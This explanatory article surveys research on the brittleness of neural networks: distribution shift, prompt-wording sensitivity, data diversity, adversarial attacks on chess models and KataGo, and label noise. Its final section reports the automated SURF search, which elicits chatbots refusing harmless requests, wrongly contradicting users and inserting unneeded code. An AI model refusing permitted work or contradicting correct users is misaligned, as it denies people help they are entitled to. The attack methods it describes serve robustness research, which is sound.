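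They then isolated the effect in neural networks. They started with a dataset in which every picture appeared twice, once with a spurious feature that matched its label and once with the feature reversed. Then they copied the matching versions until they outnumbered the reversed ones ten to one. Copying doesn't change the geometry of the data, but networks trained on the larger dataset relied more on the spurious feature. A dataset several times larger can therefore produce a more brittle network.

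People cannot always see the shortcuts a network uses. In another experiment, most of the training pictures of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and the rest had a greenish one, and the tint was not correlated with the animal. When every test picture was greenish, the accuracy of a ResNet, a standard type of image network, fell by at least 20 percentage points. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this to a hidden correlation between the label and a difference between two colour channels. They proved their results only for linear classifiers on deliberately simple tasks, and they expect deep networks on real data to fail in other ways too.

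### Models with equal test scores

The weights (1, 0) and (1/3, 1/3) both score 100% on any test set with the same mix of clear and unclear animals as the training data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, 2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. They consider underspecification a key reason models fail after release.

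In one experiment, researchers trained 50 ResNet-50 image classifiers that differed only in their random starting points. The classifiers had nearly equal scores on ordinary ImageNet photographs, but their scores varied more on ImageNet-C, which adds blur, noise and other corruptions, and on ObjectNet, which shows household objects in unusual positions and places. Medical models had the same problem with images from a type of camera missing from the training data.

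A larger test set of the same kind would not show which of two models will do better when the inputs change. Suppose that the models disagree on 1% of test images and each is right on half of those, so their scores are identical. If a change of camera raises the share of images that only the first model gets right from 0.5% to 40%, its accuracy will be about 40 points higher than the second model's. A test on shifted inputs could show which model to choose, but only for shifts that somebody has thought of.

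### Gradual and sudden decline

Lohn (2020) argues in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* that neural networks don't meet either part of the definition of brittleness, because they are too unreliable within their familiar range and get worse gradually outside it.

For inputs like the training data, Lohn compares ImageNet error rates with safety standards, as the National Academies later did, but includes the loosest standards as well as the strictest. The loosest aviation level with a numerical target allows about one failure in 1,000 hours. A system that classifies ten images a second classifies 36,000 an hour, so if every wrong image counts as a failure, it would need an accuracy of about 99.999997% to meet that target. Counting every wrong image is too harsh for a system that combines many frames, but it would take a lot of combining to get from ImageNet error rates to the target.

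Lohn tested networks on unfamiliar inputs by degrading 1,000 ImageNet photographs in ten ways, including blur, noise, darkening and patches that covered part of the image, each at ten levels. Five standard networks, none designed for such images, mostly lost accuracy gradually. With Gaussian blur, accuracy fell in a roughly straight line and then levelled off well above chance. Many small patches reduced accuracy more than one large patch covering the same area.

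Lohn also cites results for Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser. On one set of clear recordings, it got 5.2% of words wrong, against 5.8% for people. Its error rate was 18.4% with European accents, against 12.8% for people, and 21.6% with real background noise, against 11.8%. Lohn calls the system's decline comparable to people's. This understates the gap for noisy speech, where the system made nearly twice as many errors as people, though its accuracy did not collapse.

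Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, found a much steeper decline. They added noise to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, in ten equal steps, raising its standard deviation from 0 to 0.8 on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. They trained networks on clean digits and the mildest noise, using either ordinary training or one of more than 20 methods, including Spectral Decoupling and VREx, that are meant to help networks cope with new conditions. For each method, they picked the three models, out of 20, that did best at a noise level of 0.32. The table gives these models' accuracy in percent, where chance is about 10%.

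| Noise level | Small network, ordinary training | ResNet-50, ordinary training | ResNet-50, Spectral Decoupling | ResNet-50, VREx |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 77.8 | 97.4 | 97.8 | 64.6 |
| 0.40 | 47.7 | 84.0 | 92.4 | 32.1 |
| 0.48 | 26.5 | 54.8 | 76.5 | 17.4 |

The two versions of ResNet-50 with accuracies of 97.4% and 97.8% perform about equally well at the first noise level, but they are more than 20 points apart two levels later. Since one of them still reads most digits there, the noise cannot have destroyed the information needed to read them. Choosing the models that did best at noise level 0.32 exaggerates the later drops a little, because some of them were probably lucky at that level, but luck can't explain a drop of 43 points.

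Li, Hong and colleagues found that normally trained networks relied on small local details of the digits, while the method that did best under the heaviest noise relied more on overall structure. They suggest that accuracy collapses when noise breaks the correlation between the details and the label. The point at which this happens seems to depend entirely on the task and the type of shift. The same pattern appeared in LowLightCIFAR10, a set of small photographs that they made darker and grainier in steps.

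The two results are easier to reconcile if each input has a threshold, T, the level of shift at which the network starts to get it wrong. Accuracy at level d is then

A(d) = Pr(T > d)

Although the network fails abruptly on each input, its overall accuracy falls gradually if the thresholds are spread out and collapses if they are close together. Lohn's photographs were varied, so their thresholds were probably spread out. For example, a patch that completely covers a small dog would leave part of a dog that fills the frame visible. Handwritten digits are much more alike, and if a network recognises most of them by the same sort of detail, the same amount of noise will make it fail on most of them. Neither study tested this explanation.

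Performance is also likely to fall steeply when a type of shift was very rare in training. On clean digits, CLIP, a model pretrained on a huge number of captioned web images, matched networks trained from scratch. With the mildest noise, one version of it fell more than 40 points behind them. Li, Hong and colleagues think this happened because such noise was rare in CLIP's training data. When they instead rotated the digits, which is a more common kind of change, CLIP was only slightly worse than the other networks at small angles and much better at large ones.

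### The Air Force targeting test

Inputs sometimes change abruptly rather than gradually. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, published by the news site Defense One in December 2021, remains the best public account of one such change. It draws on remarks by Major General Daniel Simpson, then a senior US Air Force intelligence official. An experimental target-recognition program performed well on data from a sensor that searched for one surface-to-surface missile and viewed the scene at a slant. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above. Simpson said the program was right "maybe about 25 percent of the time", but its confidence in its answers was 90%.

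The viewing angle, the sensor and the number of missiles all changed, and the test could not separate their effects. Defense One does not report the sample size, what counted as a correct answer, or the accuracy under the original conditions. The test is therefore a useful example of a failure, but it does not measure how steeply performance falls.

The high confidence is arguably a worse problem than the low accuracy. A user who sees 90% confidence expects one answer in ten to be wrong, but here about seven or eight in ten were wrong. A program designed to refer doubtful cases to a person would have referred few of these.

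Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy pilot, similarly told Defense One that brittleness comes from having too many images from one vantage point and too few from others. Gaps in the training data explain the low accuracy better than the high confidence. A classifier usually computes its confidence from how far an input's score is from the boundary, even if the input is unlike anything in training. Suppose the cow classifier with weights of 1/3 is given a cow with s = 1 on a background of −20, ten times as strong as any in training. The score is −6.3, and the standard formula, 1/(1 + e^(−6.3)), gives 99.8% confidence that the cow is a camel.

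The obvious remedy is to collect images of the missing views. This is easier for driverless cars than for the military, because pictures of foreign missiles from every angle are hard to get. Developers increasingly use artificially generated images instead.

### Current vision and language models

ImageNet-C is no longer a good test of unfamiliar conditions, because web-scale training sets already contain blurred, noisy and compressed pictures. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) therefore introduced six distortions that hardly ever occur online, such as rebuilding a photograph as a mosaic of other photographs. In tests of 58 vision models and 19 people, the distortions greatly reduced the accuracy of most models, but the best models matched or beat the best people. In earlier studies, people had usually done better.

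How bad an image looks to a person is still a poor guide to how well a model will handle it. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models that answer questions about images, using 133 distorted versions of each image. On a benchmark of mostly perceptual questions, severe darkening lowered accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while a mild, barely noticeable glass blur lowered it by 8.1. Most mild distortions lowered accuracy by a point or less, but enlarging or warping an image could lower it by up to 34 points, and turning an image upside down did more harm than 39 of the 42 severe distortions. Larger models were not consistently safer. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites another benchmark in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly correlated.

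Language models can also become less accurate when only the wording of a prompt changes. According to *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), the accuracy of Llama-2-70B-chat, released in 2023, varied by 45 points between the best and worst wording of the same prompts. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) ran similar tests on newer models, changing the wording or layout of multiple-choice questions without changing the answer. For each type of change, the table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, from the most harmful variant, averaged over six benchmarks.

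| Model | Typos and spacing | Extra symbols around the prompt | Added context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 1.9 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing did little harm to most models, perhaps because a language model wrote the paraphrases and tidied up the questions. Typos hurt every model, and the largest models handled typos only a little better than the smallest. GPT-5 might have done better with more reasoning, though reasoning helped Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly. With step-by-step reasoning, the most damaging changes lowered its score by 2.4 points, compared with 2.8 without it.

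Some changes to the input still lower accuracy gradually, and others steeply. In two large open models, accuracy fell fairly steadily as Romanou and colleagues added typos, but more sharply when they added many quotation marks. Two changes together usually lowered accuracy more than one, and some pairs lowered the accuracy of a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, by about 45%.

The losses look much larger if a model has to get every version of a question right. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open models about 20 rewordings of each problem. Phi-4 solved 93.4% of school mathematics problems in their original wording, but only 38.2% in every wording. A low failure rate for each wording is enough to produce this drop. If each of 20 rewordings independently made 4.4% of the originally correct answers wrong, 41% of those answers would stay correct in every wording, which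 matches Phi-4's result. One user asking once would rarely see a failure, but thousands of users asking in their own words would find them.

The 38.2% is probably too pessimistic. Language models wrote the rewordings, checked that the answers stayed the same and graded the responses, and Thakur and colleagues did not compare the models' judgements with people's. Some rewordings removed content or added ambiguity. When other models did these jobs, the share of problems that went from right to wrong, averaged over all models and benchmarks, fell from 46% to between 34% and 36%. Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, but this is partly because a model that scores 93% can gain at most seven points.

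A model's score can change for reasons other than wrong answers. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) compared four models on seven tasks with five families of prompt layout, and found that much of the variation in accuracy came from answers that the grading program could not parse. Such answers are a minor nuisance to a human reader but cause failures in software that depends on them. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), by contrast, rewording 262 questions about what to protect first, such as a dog or a watercolour left out in the rain, produced no statistically reliable change in four models' choices.

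Underspecification is still a practical problem for anyone choosing a model by its benchmark score. Romanou and colleagues ranked six open models before and after each single change, and the order differed in 63% of cases.

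## Whether more and more varied data make networks less brittle

When a network fails on unfamiliar inputs, developers usually collect more data. They can collect more of the same kind or look for new sources, and the choice matters a good deal. The effects are hard to measure because a network that gets better at familiar images usually gets better at unfamiliar ones too.

### Measuring robustness apart from accuracy

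Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers on ImageNet and on several related sets of photographs. One of these, ImageNetV2, is a reproduction of ImageNet's test set with new photographs. People do about equally well on both, but every network did worse on the new photographs. When Taori and colleagues plotted accuracy on ImageNetV2 against accuracy on ImageNet, the 78 standard networks lay almost exactly on one line, which has the form

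ln(β/(1 − β)) = a + b · ln(x/(1 − x))

Here x is a network's accuracy on the original test and β(x) is the accuracy that the line predicts on the shifted one. Effective robustness is the network's height above the line:

ρ = (accuracy on the shifted test) − β(accuracy on the original test)

Suppose network A scores 80% on the original test and 75% on the shifted one, while network B scores 90% and 76%. If a is −0.43 and b is 0.86, a standard network with A's original accuracy would score 68% on the shifted test, and one with B's would score 81%. A's effective robustness is therefore +7 points and B's is −5, even though B gets more of the shifted images right.

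A remedy can have a high effective robustness (ρ) and still lower accuracy on the shifted test. Networks trained to resist tiny hostile changes to an image had an average ρ of 6.7 points on a test that used the worst of several neighbouring video frames. But for ResNet-50 networks, this training lowered accuracy on those worst frames by 8.5 points on average. ρ was high because accuracy on the original frames fell even more. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also checking that a remedy raises accuracy on the shifted test.

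### More data

Training on a random subset of ImageNet lowers a network's accuracy on both ordinary and shifted images, but the network stays on the line that relates the two accuracies. So adding images from the same source should reduce failures on shifted images only as much as the gain in ordinary accuracy predicts.

Taori and colleagues found that only larger and more diverse training sets helped with several natural shifts, and the gains were small. On the shifted image collections, a network trained on a billion Instagram photographs had an effective robustness of 1.5 points. A huge dataset did not guarantee even a small gain, since two networks trained with the same 300 million Google images scored 1.1 and −0.23.

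Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, studied dataset size more systematically. They assembled JANuS, which contains images of 100 kinds of object from four sources, and trained a ResNet-50 on different amounts of it. The table gives the network's percentage accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs and its average accuracy on four shifted tests, which include sketches, artworks, and photographs chosen because an earlier network misclassified them.

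| Training images | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | ImageNet | 87.0 | 42.4 |
| 240,000 | ImageNet and OpenImages | 90.4 | 51.1 |
| 480,000 | ImageNet and LAION | 90.1 | 57.0 |
| 1.2 million | JANuS mixture | 90.8 | 65.5 |
| 2.4 million | JANuS mixture and YFCC | 92.7 | 70.2 |

Accuracy on shifted data rose by 28 percentage points, while accuracy on ordinary data rose by less than six. Feuer and colleagues describe the returns as diminishing, which is true in percentage points, but each doubling of the data removed a fairly steady 12% to 15% of the remaining errors. At that rate, halving the errors takes more than 20 times as much data.

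But the larger datasets also had more varied sources, so the table can't separate the effect of size from that of variety. Another of the study's results suggests that size alone helps less than size and variety together. A ResNet-50 trained on the full ImageNet, also about 1.2 million images, scored 95.6% on ordinary photographs but only 50.5% on the shifted ones, 15 points below the network trained on the JANuS mixture. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of variety either, because full ImageNet covers 1,000 kinds of object and only about a tenth of its images show the 100 kinds in the test.

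Feuer and colleagues also compared more than 650 pretrained models. A ResNet-50 trained on nearly 800 times as much data as ImageNet scored 74% on the shifted tests, only four points more than the best network in the table. Architecture also mattered. After training on ImageNet alone, VOLO, a newer design, recognised 55% of the objects in sketches, while VGG-16, a much older one, recognised 25%. These comparisons are weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because public models differ in many ways at once.

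These results are for image classifiers from 2023 and earlier. Web-scale training has since become normal, and the best vision models did at least as well as people in the LAION-C tests of 2025. The 2023 figures are still useful for seeing how brittleness varies with training data, but not for judging how well current models perform.

### More varied data

CLIP was among the first models to rise far above the usual line. It lost about six points on ImageNetV2, while most ImageNet models lost about 12. Any of several differences from earlier classifiers could have been the cause. CLIP had 400 million training images, the images came from all over the web, it learned from captions instead of fixed labels, it received a written prompt for each category at test time, and it used a contrastive loss, which rewards a network for matching each image with its own caption.

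Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested these explanations one at a time. To test the effect of captions, they recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one set of models on the photographs with captions and another on the same photographs with ordinary labels. Both sets followed about the same line, far below CLIP's, so captions alone did not make the models more robust.

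They then tried the reverse, keeping varied images and removing most of the language. They started with YFCC-15M, a collection of almost 15 million captioned Flickr images on which CLIP-style training gives high effective robustness. They trained a network first on the images alone, and then to recognize categories using the 11% of images whose captions contained the name of exactly one ImageNet category. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on shifted tests, close to the 37.9% and 19.9% of a CLIP model trained on all the images and captions.

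In over a hundred experiments, changing CLIP's prompts gave no more effective robustness than mixing its answers with random guesses. Contrastive losses did little for the robustness of networks trained on ImageNet. Fang and colleagues ruled out the size of the training set by citing the earlier finding that networks trained on random subsets of the data stay on the line. That left the training distribution, and they concluded that the greater diversity of CLIP's training data explained almost all of its robustness.

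The experiments did not measure diversity, however, or vary it in steps. They show that some image collections produce more robust networks than others of a similar kind, and diversity is the most plausible reason. That explanation also fits what is known about shortcut features. A cow's background is a less reliable clue when the training images include cartoons, toys and cows on beaches. A larger dataset without that variety can even strengthen a shortcut, as Nagarajan's copied images did.

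In later work, Feuer and colleagues agree that captions give no advantage once the images are the same. Their network trained on 2.4 million images was about as robust as a CLIP ResNet-50 trained on 400 million. But they reject the claim that little besides data matters, because newer architectures such as VOLO do not fall on the usual line. They also cite a 2022 study by Santurkar and co-authors, who found that captions helped networks transfer to new tasks if the dataset was large and the captions were descriptive and consistent.

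Robustness gained from varied data can also disappear in later training. Fang and colleagues cite experiments in which effective robustness fell almost steadily during fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower dataset. In experiments by Feuer and colleagues, fine-tuning on 100 ImageNet categories raised one ResNet-50's accuracy under distribution shift from 50.5% to 56.4%, but lowered another's from 53.8% to 49.9%. The second network had first been trained on a much larger dataset.

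### Chess models that make illegal moves

It is hard to tell whether a network trained on photographs has learned the right concept of a cow, because no exact rule defines one. Chess has exact rules, so Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, trained small language models on written lists of chess moves and checked whether the models' next moves were legal. Each model has 86 million parameters, and those with ordinary next-word training never saw a board or the rules.

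Balogh and Jelasity then had programs play against the models to provoke illegal replies. The strongest program plays whichever legal move leads the model to give the highest probability to any single illegal reply. A weaker opponent moves at random. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 games in which each opponent provoked an illegal move from models with ordinary next-word training.

| Training games | Start of the test game | Random opponent | Strongest attack |
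|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random | From the training data | 95.4 | 99.6 |
| 2 million random | From the training data | 85.4 | 99.9 |
| 10 million random | From the training data | 67.3 | 97.2 |
| 16 million human | From the training data | 10.7 | about 39 |
| 16 million human | 10 random moves per player | 24.4 | 66.7 |
| 16 million human | 20 random moves per player | 36.0 | 78.5 |
| 16 million human | 30 random moves per player | 49.5 | 86.4 |

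Among the models trained on random games, 20 times as much data cut failures against the random opponent by almost a third but hardly changed how often the strongest attack succeeded. On ordinary test games, the model trained on 10 million games made legal moves at least 99.75% of the time. It was almost impossible to tell from this average that an opponent could force an error in nearly every game. Balogh and Jelasity credit the improvement to dataset size, but every model went through its dataset three times, so the models with more games also trained for more steps.

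The model trained on 16 million human games looked much better, except when games began from unusual positions. People rarely make illegal moves or terrible ones, so next-word training gives a model no way to tell the two apart. Balogh and Jelasity suspect that the model mostly steers games back towards familiar positions, where a strategically sensible move is also a legal one. If so, the model is relying on another shortcut, which can fail after a random opening.

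Many of the models also became suddenly unreliable once a game passed 150 moves. Balogh and Jelasity had removed all longer games from the training data, so it contained no moves past that point. The rules of chess are the same at move 151, but what the models had learned depended on the length of the sequence. Adding another 16 million games filtered the same way would not fill this gap. The problem was worst in models trained on large datasets to predict every legal move at once, a method meant to teach the rules more directly.

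### Why resisting an attack can take more examples

A learner may need far more data to withstand the worst small change to an input than to get the unchanged input right. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, prove this for a simple case. An input consists of d numbers and belongs to a class y, which is 1 or −1. Each number is

xᵢ = y · θᵢ + σ · (random noise)

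where θᵢ is about 1 in size and σ is a small multiple of d^(1/4). One number is almost useless as a clue to the class, but all of them together are enough. A learner can take a single training example, multiply it by its label and use the result as a set of weights wᵢ. It then classifies a new input by whether Σ wᵢxᵢ is positive.

Let d be 10,000 and σ be 5. For a new input of class 1, the score averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost never negative. Now suppose an attacker may change each number by up to ε = 0.25, a twentieth of the size of the noise. Random noise raises some terms of the score and lowers others, and most of it cancels. The attacker lowers every term, so the changes add up:

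ε · Σ |wᵢ| ≈ 0.25 · 40,700 ≈ 10,200

This is enough to cancel the average score and leave the classifier right only about half the time. Most of the damage comes from noise in the weights that came from the single training example. Averaging four examples halves this noise, reduces the damage to about 5,400 and raises accuracy under attack to more than 99.9%.

With n examples, the noise in each weight is σ/√n and the damage is roughly ε · d · σ/√n. To keep that below the average score, d, the learner needs

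n > ε²σ², which is proportional to ε²√d

If inputs contain 100 times as many numbers, resisting the attack takes ten times as many examples, while one example is still enough for ordinary accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues prove that every learning algorithm does little better than guessing under attack when it has fewer than a constant times ε²√d / log d examples. The proof uses only one fixed change for each class, so the attacker does not need to study the network.

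The need for extra examples depends on the kind of data. Schmidt and colleagues also analysed inputs in which every number is 1 or −1. A classifier that first rounds each number back to 1 or −1 removes any small change, and one example is then enough again. This may be why networks had reached about 90% accuracy under attack on MNIST, whose handwritten digits are almost pure black and white. On CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs, a network trained to resist attacks got about 87% of new images right normally and 47% under attack. It had resisted the attacks on nearly all of its training images, but this resistance often failed to carry over to new ones. The survey *It Is All About Data* (2023) describes another study of noisy inputs like those in the first case, which found that reaching the same accuracy under attack takes at least as many examples as reaching it on unchanged inputs.

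### Go programs and the cyclic attack

Go is a favourable test of the idea that enough data will remove brittleness. Programs such as KataGo learn by playing against themselves, so developers can generate as many training games as they can pay for. The programs are far stronger than human players, and an opponent can only choose from a limited set of legal moves. In Go, a player captures stones by surrounding them.

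In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and co-authors nevertheless beat KataGo by training a second program solely to win against a fixed copy of it. This attacker lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then surrounds the ring of stones KataGo has made. KataGo could save the ring but doesn't respond until it is too late. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the attack wins more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings. The attacker otherwise plays badly and loses to human amateurs. One of the researchers learned the attack and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

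KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded by starting some of its training games from positions with such rings, at first 0.08% of them and later a few tenths of a percent. The original attack stopped working. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then trained new attackers against this version of KataGo and against two defences of their own. For the first defence, they spent nine rounds alternately training an attacker and training KataGo to beat it. For the second, they built a new Go program on a vision transformer, in case the weakness came from KataGo's convolutional network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods. The table gives the new attackers' results. "Visits" measures how much the defending program searches ahead before each move.

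| Defence | New attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Added ring positions, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added ring positions, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring with a small group inside | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 512 | 81% |
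| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Long ring | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, and more search sometimes stopped them. But the attackers needed relatively little computing, and the long-ring attacker used less than 5% of what had gone into the program it beat. To a person, the different rings look like minor variations on one trick, and an amateur who understands one can usually handle the others.

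Wu attributes the failure to a lack of relevant data. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the experiments, Wu writes that rings are rare in self-play and that lessons from ordinary fights between groups don't carry over well enough. Rings also vary in size, the space inside them, whether the inner group is alive, and many other ways. Even ten such features with two possibilities each would make 1,024 kinds of ring, and an attacker needs just one that KataGo plays badly.

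The attack in which KataGo gives away two stones has a different cause. It depends on superko, a rule against repeating an earlier position, which changes the right move in far fewer than 1% of positions. KataGo receives the rule as an input, but Wu found that in these positions its predictions stay the same whichever version of the rule applies. A network that doesn't use such an input can still score almost as well on average.

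Later work has made some progress. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2025) combined convolutional and transformer layers in one network and cut an attacking program's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. That is a large improvement against one attack, but KataGo's history suggests that the new network shouldn't be called robust until it has been tested against attackers trained specifically to beat it. *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, an undated interview published by Go Magic, still includes circular groups among the weaknesses of Go programs.

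### What more data can fix

More varied data help most with changes that occur naturally and appear in some available source, such as sketches, odd camera angles or unfamiliar backgrounds. They can't help with situations that the collection process excludes, such as the 151st move of a chess game, and they help only slowly with rules that almost never affect the answer.

Deliberate attacks are harder to prevent because an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. Suppose more data cut a network's failure rate from one in 10,000 inputs to one in 100,000. An ordinary user then meets a tenth as many failures. Even an attacker who tried random inputs would still find a failure, after about 100,000 attempts instead of 10,000. A program like the one that beat the chess models needs far fewer attempts because it searches for weak points.

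Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program, since defending against any one known attack takes little computing. But over their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them.

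## How errors and corruption in training data change failures

Larger datasets usually contain more mistakes, and how these affect rare failures depends on what caused them. Annotators' occasional slips scatter random errors across the dataset, which create many small pockets of failure. A misleading instruction to every annotator, or a careless combination of datasets, causes systematic errors that recur on one kind of input. A saboteur who plants bad examples can choose which inputs they affect. Systematic and planted errors can make a model fail almost every time a particular cue appears. A test of average accuracy may miss all of these failures.

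### Wrong labels and small pockets of error

A large network can fit wrong labels as well as right ones. The usual loss for a classifier is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the label in the dataset. To get a loss of 0.01 on a cat labelled "dog", the network has to give "dog" a probability of 99%, so it becomes confidently wrong about that picture. It may still get nearly every new cat right, a result called benign overfitting, because the correctly labelled cats determine its answers everywhere except very close to the mislabelled picture.

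Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues (2020), in *How benign is benign overfitting?*, prove that it can be far from benign when someone is able to make small changes to the inputs. In a simplified version of their argument, inputs fall into K equally likely regions, each with one correct label, and an attacker can move an input anywhere within its region. The network fits all m training examples, of which a share η have wrong labels. A region is safe only if it contains no mislabelled example, and the chance of that is about e^(−ηm/K). The attacker can therefore succeed on at least this share of inputs:

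vulnerable share ≈ 1 − e^(−ηm/K)

If K is 10,000 and 1% of the labels are wrong, the vulnerable share is about 10% with 100,000 training examples, 63% with a million and more than 99.99% with ten million. The share rises because a larger training set contains more wrong labels, even when only 1% of them are wrong. A network that is wrong only at the mislabelled points would still have a test error of almost zero.

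To test this, Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues took one handwritten 0 and one handwritten 1, added random noise to make 4,000 training images, and flipped some of the labels. They trained a network until it fitted every label. Over a range of label error rates, its ordinary test error stayed close to zero while its error under attack rose sharply. In the network's internal representation, most of the successful attacks lay close to mislabelled training images of the opposite class. On the full MNIST dataset, error under attack also rose much faster than ordinary error.

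The network fitted the correct labels first, and attacks succeeded less often at that stage, so stopping training early helps protect against them. Adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked images, also helps. After the researchers randomised 15% of MNIST's labels, an ordinary network fitted all of them. An adversarially trained network failed to fit 997 training labels, 994 of which were randomised, but it still fitted most of the 9,000 randomised labels (15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images).

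A network trained adversarially also failed to fit some unusual but correctly labelled training images and then misclassified similar test images, as Feldman's long-tail theory predicts. Mild adversarial training lowered one ResNet-50's ordinary test accuracy from 95.3% to 92.8%, and stronger training lowered it to 81.6%. The failure to fit unusual images probably explains only part of the drop.

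Paleka and Sanyal (2022), in *A law of adversarial risk, interpolation, and label noise*, removed the assumption that each region has a single correct label, but the resulting theorem guarantees very little in practice. For MNIST it would need around 10^784 training images, whereas experiments show the effect with 50,000. They also proved that a much better guarantee is impossible without further assumptions about the data or the learning method. Something about how real networks learn must therefore make the pockets of error larger than the theorem requires. Hao and Zhang (2024), in *The Surprising Harmfulness of Benign Overfitting for Adversarial Robustness*, proved that this happens in one case, a linear model that fits noisy data with the smallest possible weights.

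Human labelling mistakes harm robustness less than these theorems might suggest. In Paleka and Sanyal's experiments, they did less harm than uniformly random errors at the same rate, perhaps because people tend to mislabel pictures that are ambiguous.

### When a better score goes with worse results elsewhere

Networks that score higher on familiar images usually score higher on unfamiliar ones too, but wrong labels can reverse this. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images showing 30 kinds of object. They arranged the data so that an object's type correlated with its region of the world, and applied label noise with a probability of 0.5. Among networks that fitted every label, those with higher accuracy on familiar images had lower accuracy on unfamiliar ones. The two accuracies rose together among networks trained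 on clean labels and, less closely, among networks that did not fully fit the noisy labels, for instance because training stopped early.

The features that really identify an object cannot explain a wrong label, so the network has to fit it with irrelevant details. Suppose a classifier gives an input a score of 2, where anything above zero is correct, and also puts a weight of 0.05 on each of 200 irrelevant features. If each feature varies independently around zero with a standard deviation of 1, their effects mostly cancel and typically change the score by about 0.05 · √200, or 0.7. Now suppose a change of conditions moves every feature by half a unit in the harmful direction:

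loss of score = 200 · 0.05 · 0.5 = 5

The answer is now wrong. With only 20 such features, the loss would be 0.5 and the answer would still be right.

When some labels are wrong, adding training data can make a classifier less accurate on shifted inputs. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues showed this in a simulated task with one relevant feature and 299 irrelevant ones. As they added training examples, accuracy on familiar inputs rose with or without label noise. Accuracy on shifted inputs rose with clean labels but fell with noisy ones, because a larger dataset contained more wrong labels and the classifier used more irrelevant features to fit them.

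The reversal occurs only under fairly special conditions. In the simulation it faded when the shift no longer pushed against the classifier's weights, and in the image experiments it also required a spurious correlation. A noise level of 0.5 is much higher than that of most carefully labelled datasets. Still, the experiments are a good reason not to assume a large, noisy dataset will be safer than a small, clean one.

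### Correct examples that teach the wrong cue

A dataset can cause systematic failures even if every example in it is correct. After next-word training, developers post-train language models on a combination of many smaller datasets, which teach behaviours such as writing code, refusing dangerous requests or correcting users' mistakes. Each dataset has its own patterns of wording and layout. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that models often learn to associate a behaviour with these patterns instead of with the situations where it is appropriate.

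For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 denied that 5+8=13 and then gave 13 as the correct answer. Claude Opus 4.5 treated a message about a child locked in a room as a riddle. Murray and colleagues found such failures with a program called SURF. It starts from a description of an unwanted behaviour and a list of features that a prompt might have, such as formal vocabulary. One language model writes prompts that combine up to five features, another scores the replies, and SURF favours the features that led to the worst replies. The table gives the percentage of each search's 75 final outputs in which the model showed the behaviour inappropriately.

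| Model | Refusing a harmless request | Wrongly contradicting the user | Analysis that ignores the user's needs | Unneeded code | Unneeded mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100 | 52 | 12 | 28 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100 | 39 | 91 | 15 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 | 9 | 39 | 32 | 0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 100 | 23 | 63 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemini 3 | 13 | 12 | 88 | 12 | 8 |
| Grok 4.1 mini | 100 | 13 | 60 | 4 | 24 |
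| Tülu 3 | 97 | 85 | 100 | 47 | 13 |

The search keeps the worst prompts it can find, so these scores don't measure everyday failure rates. A score of 100 means that the search found 75 failures, however rarely ordinary users write similar prompts. A low score could also mean that the search worked badly, which Murray and colleagues consider possible for mathematics.

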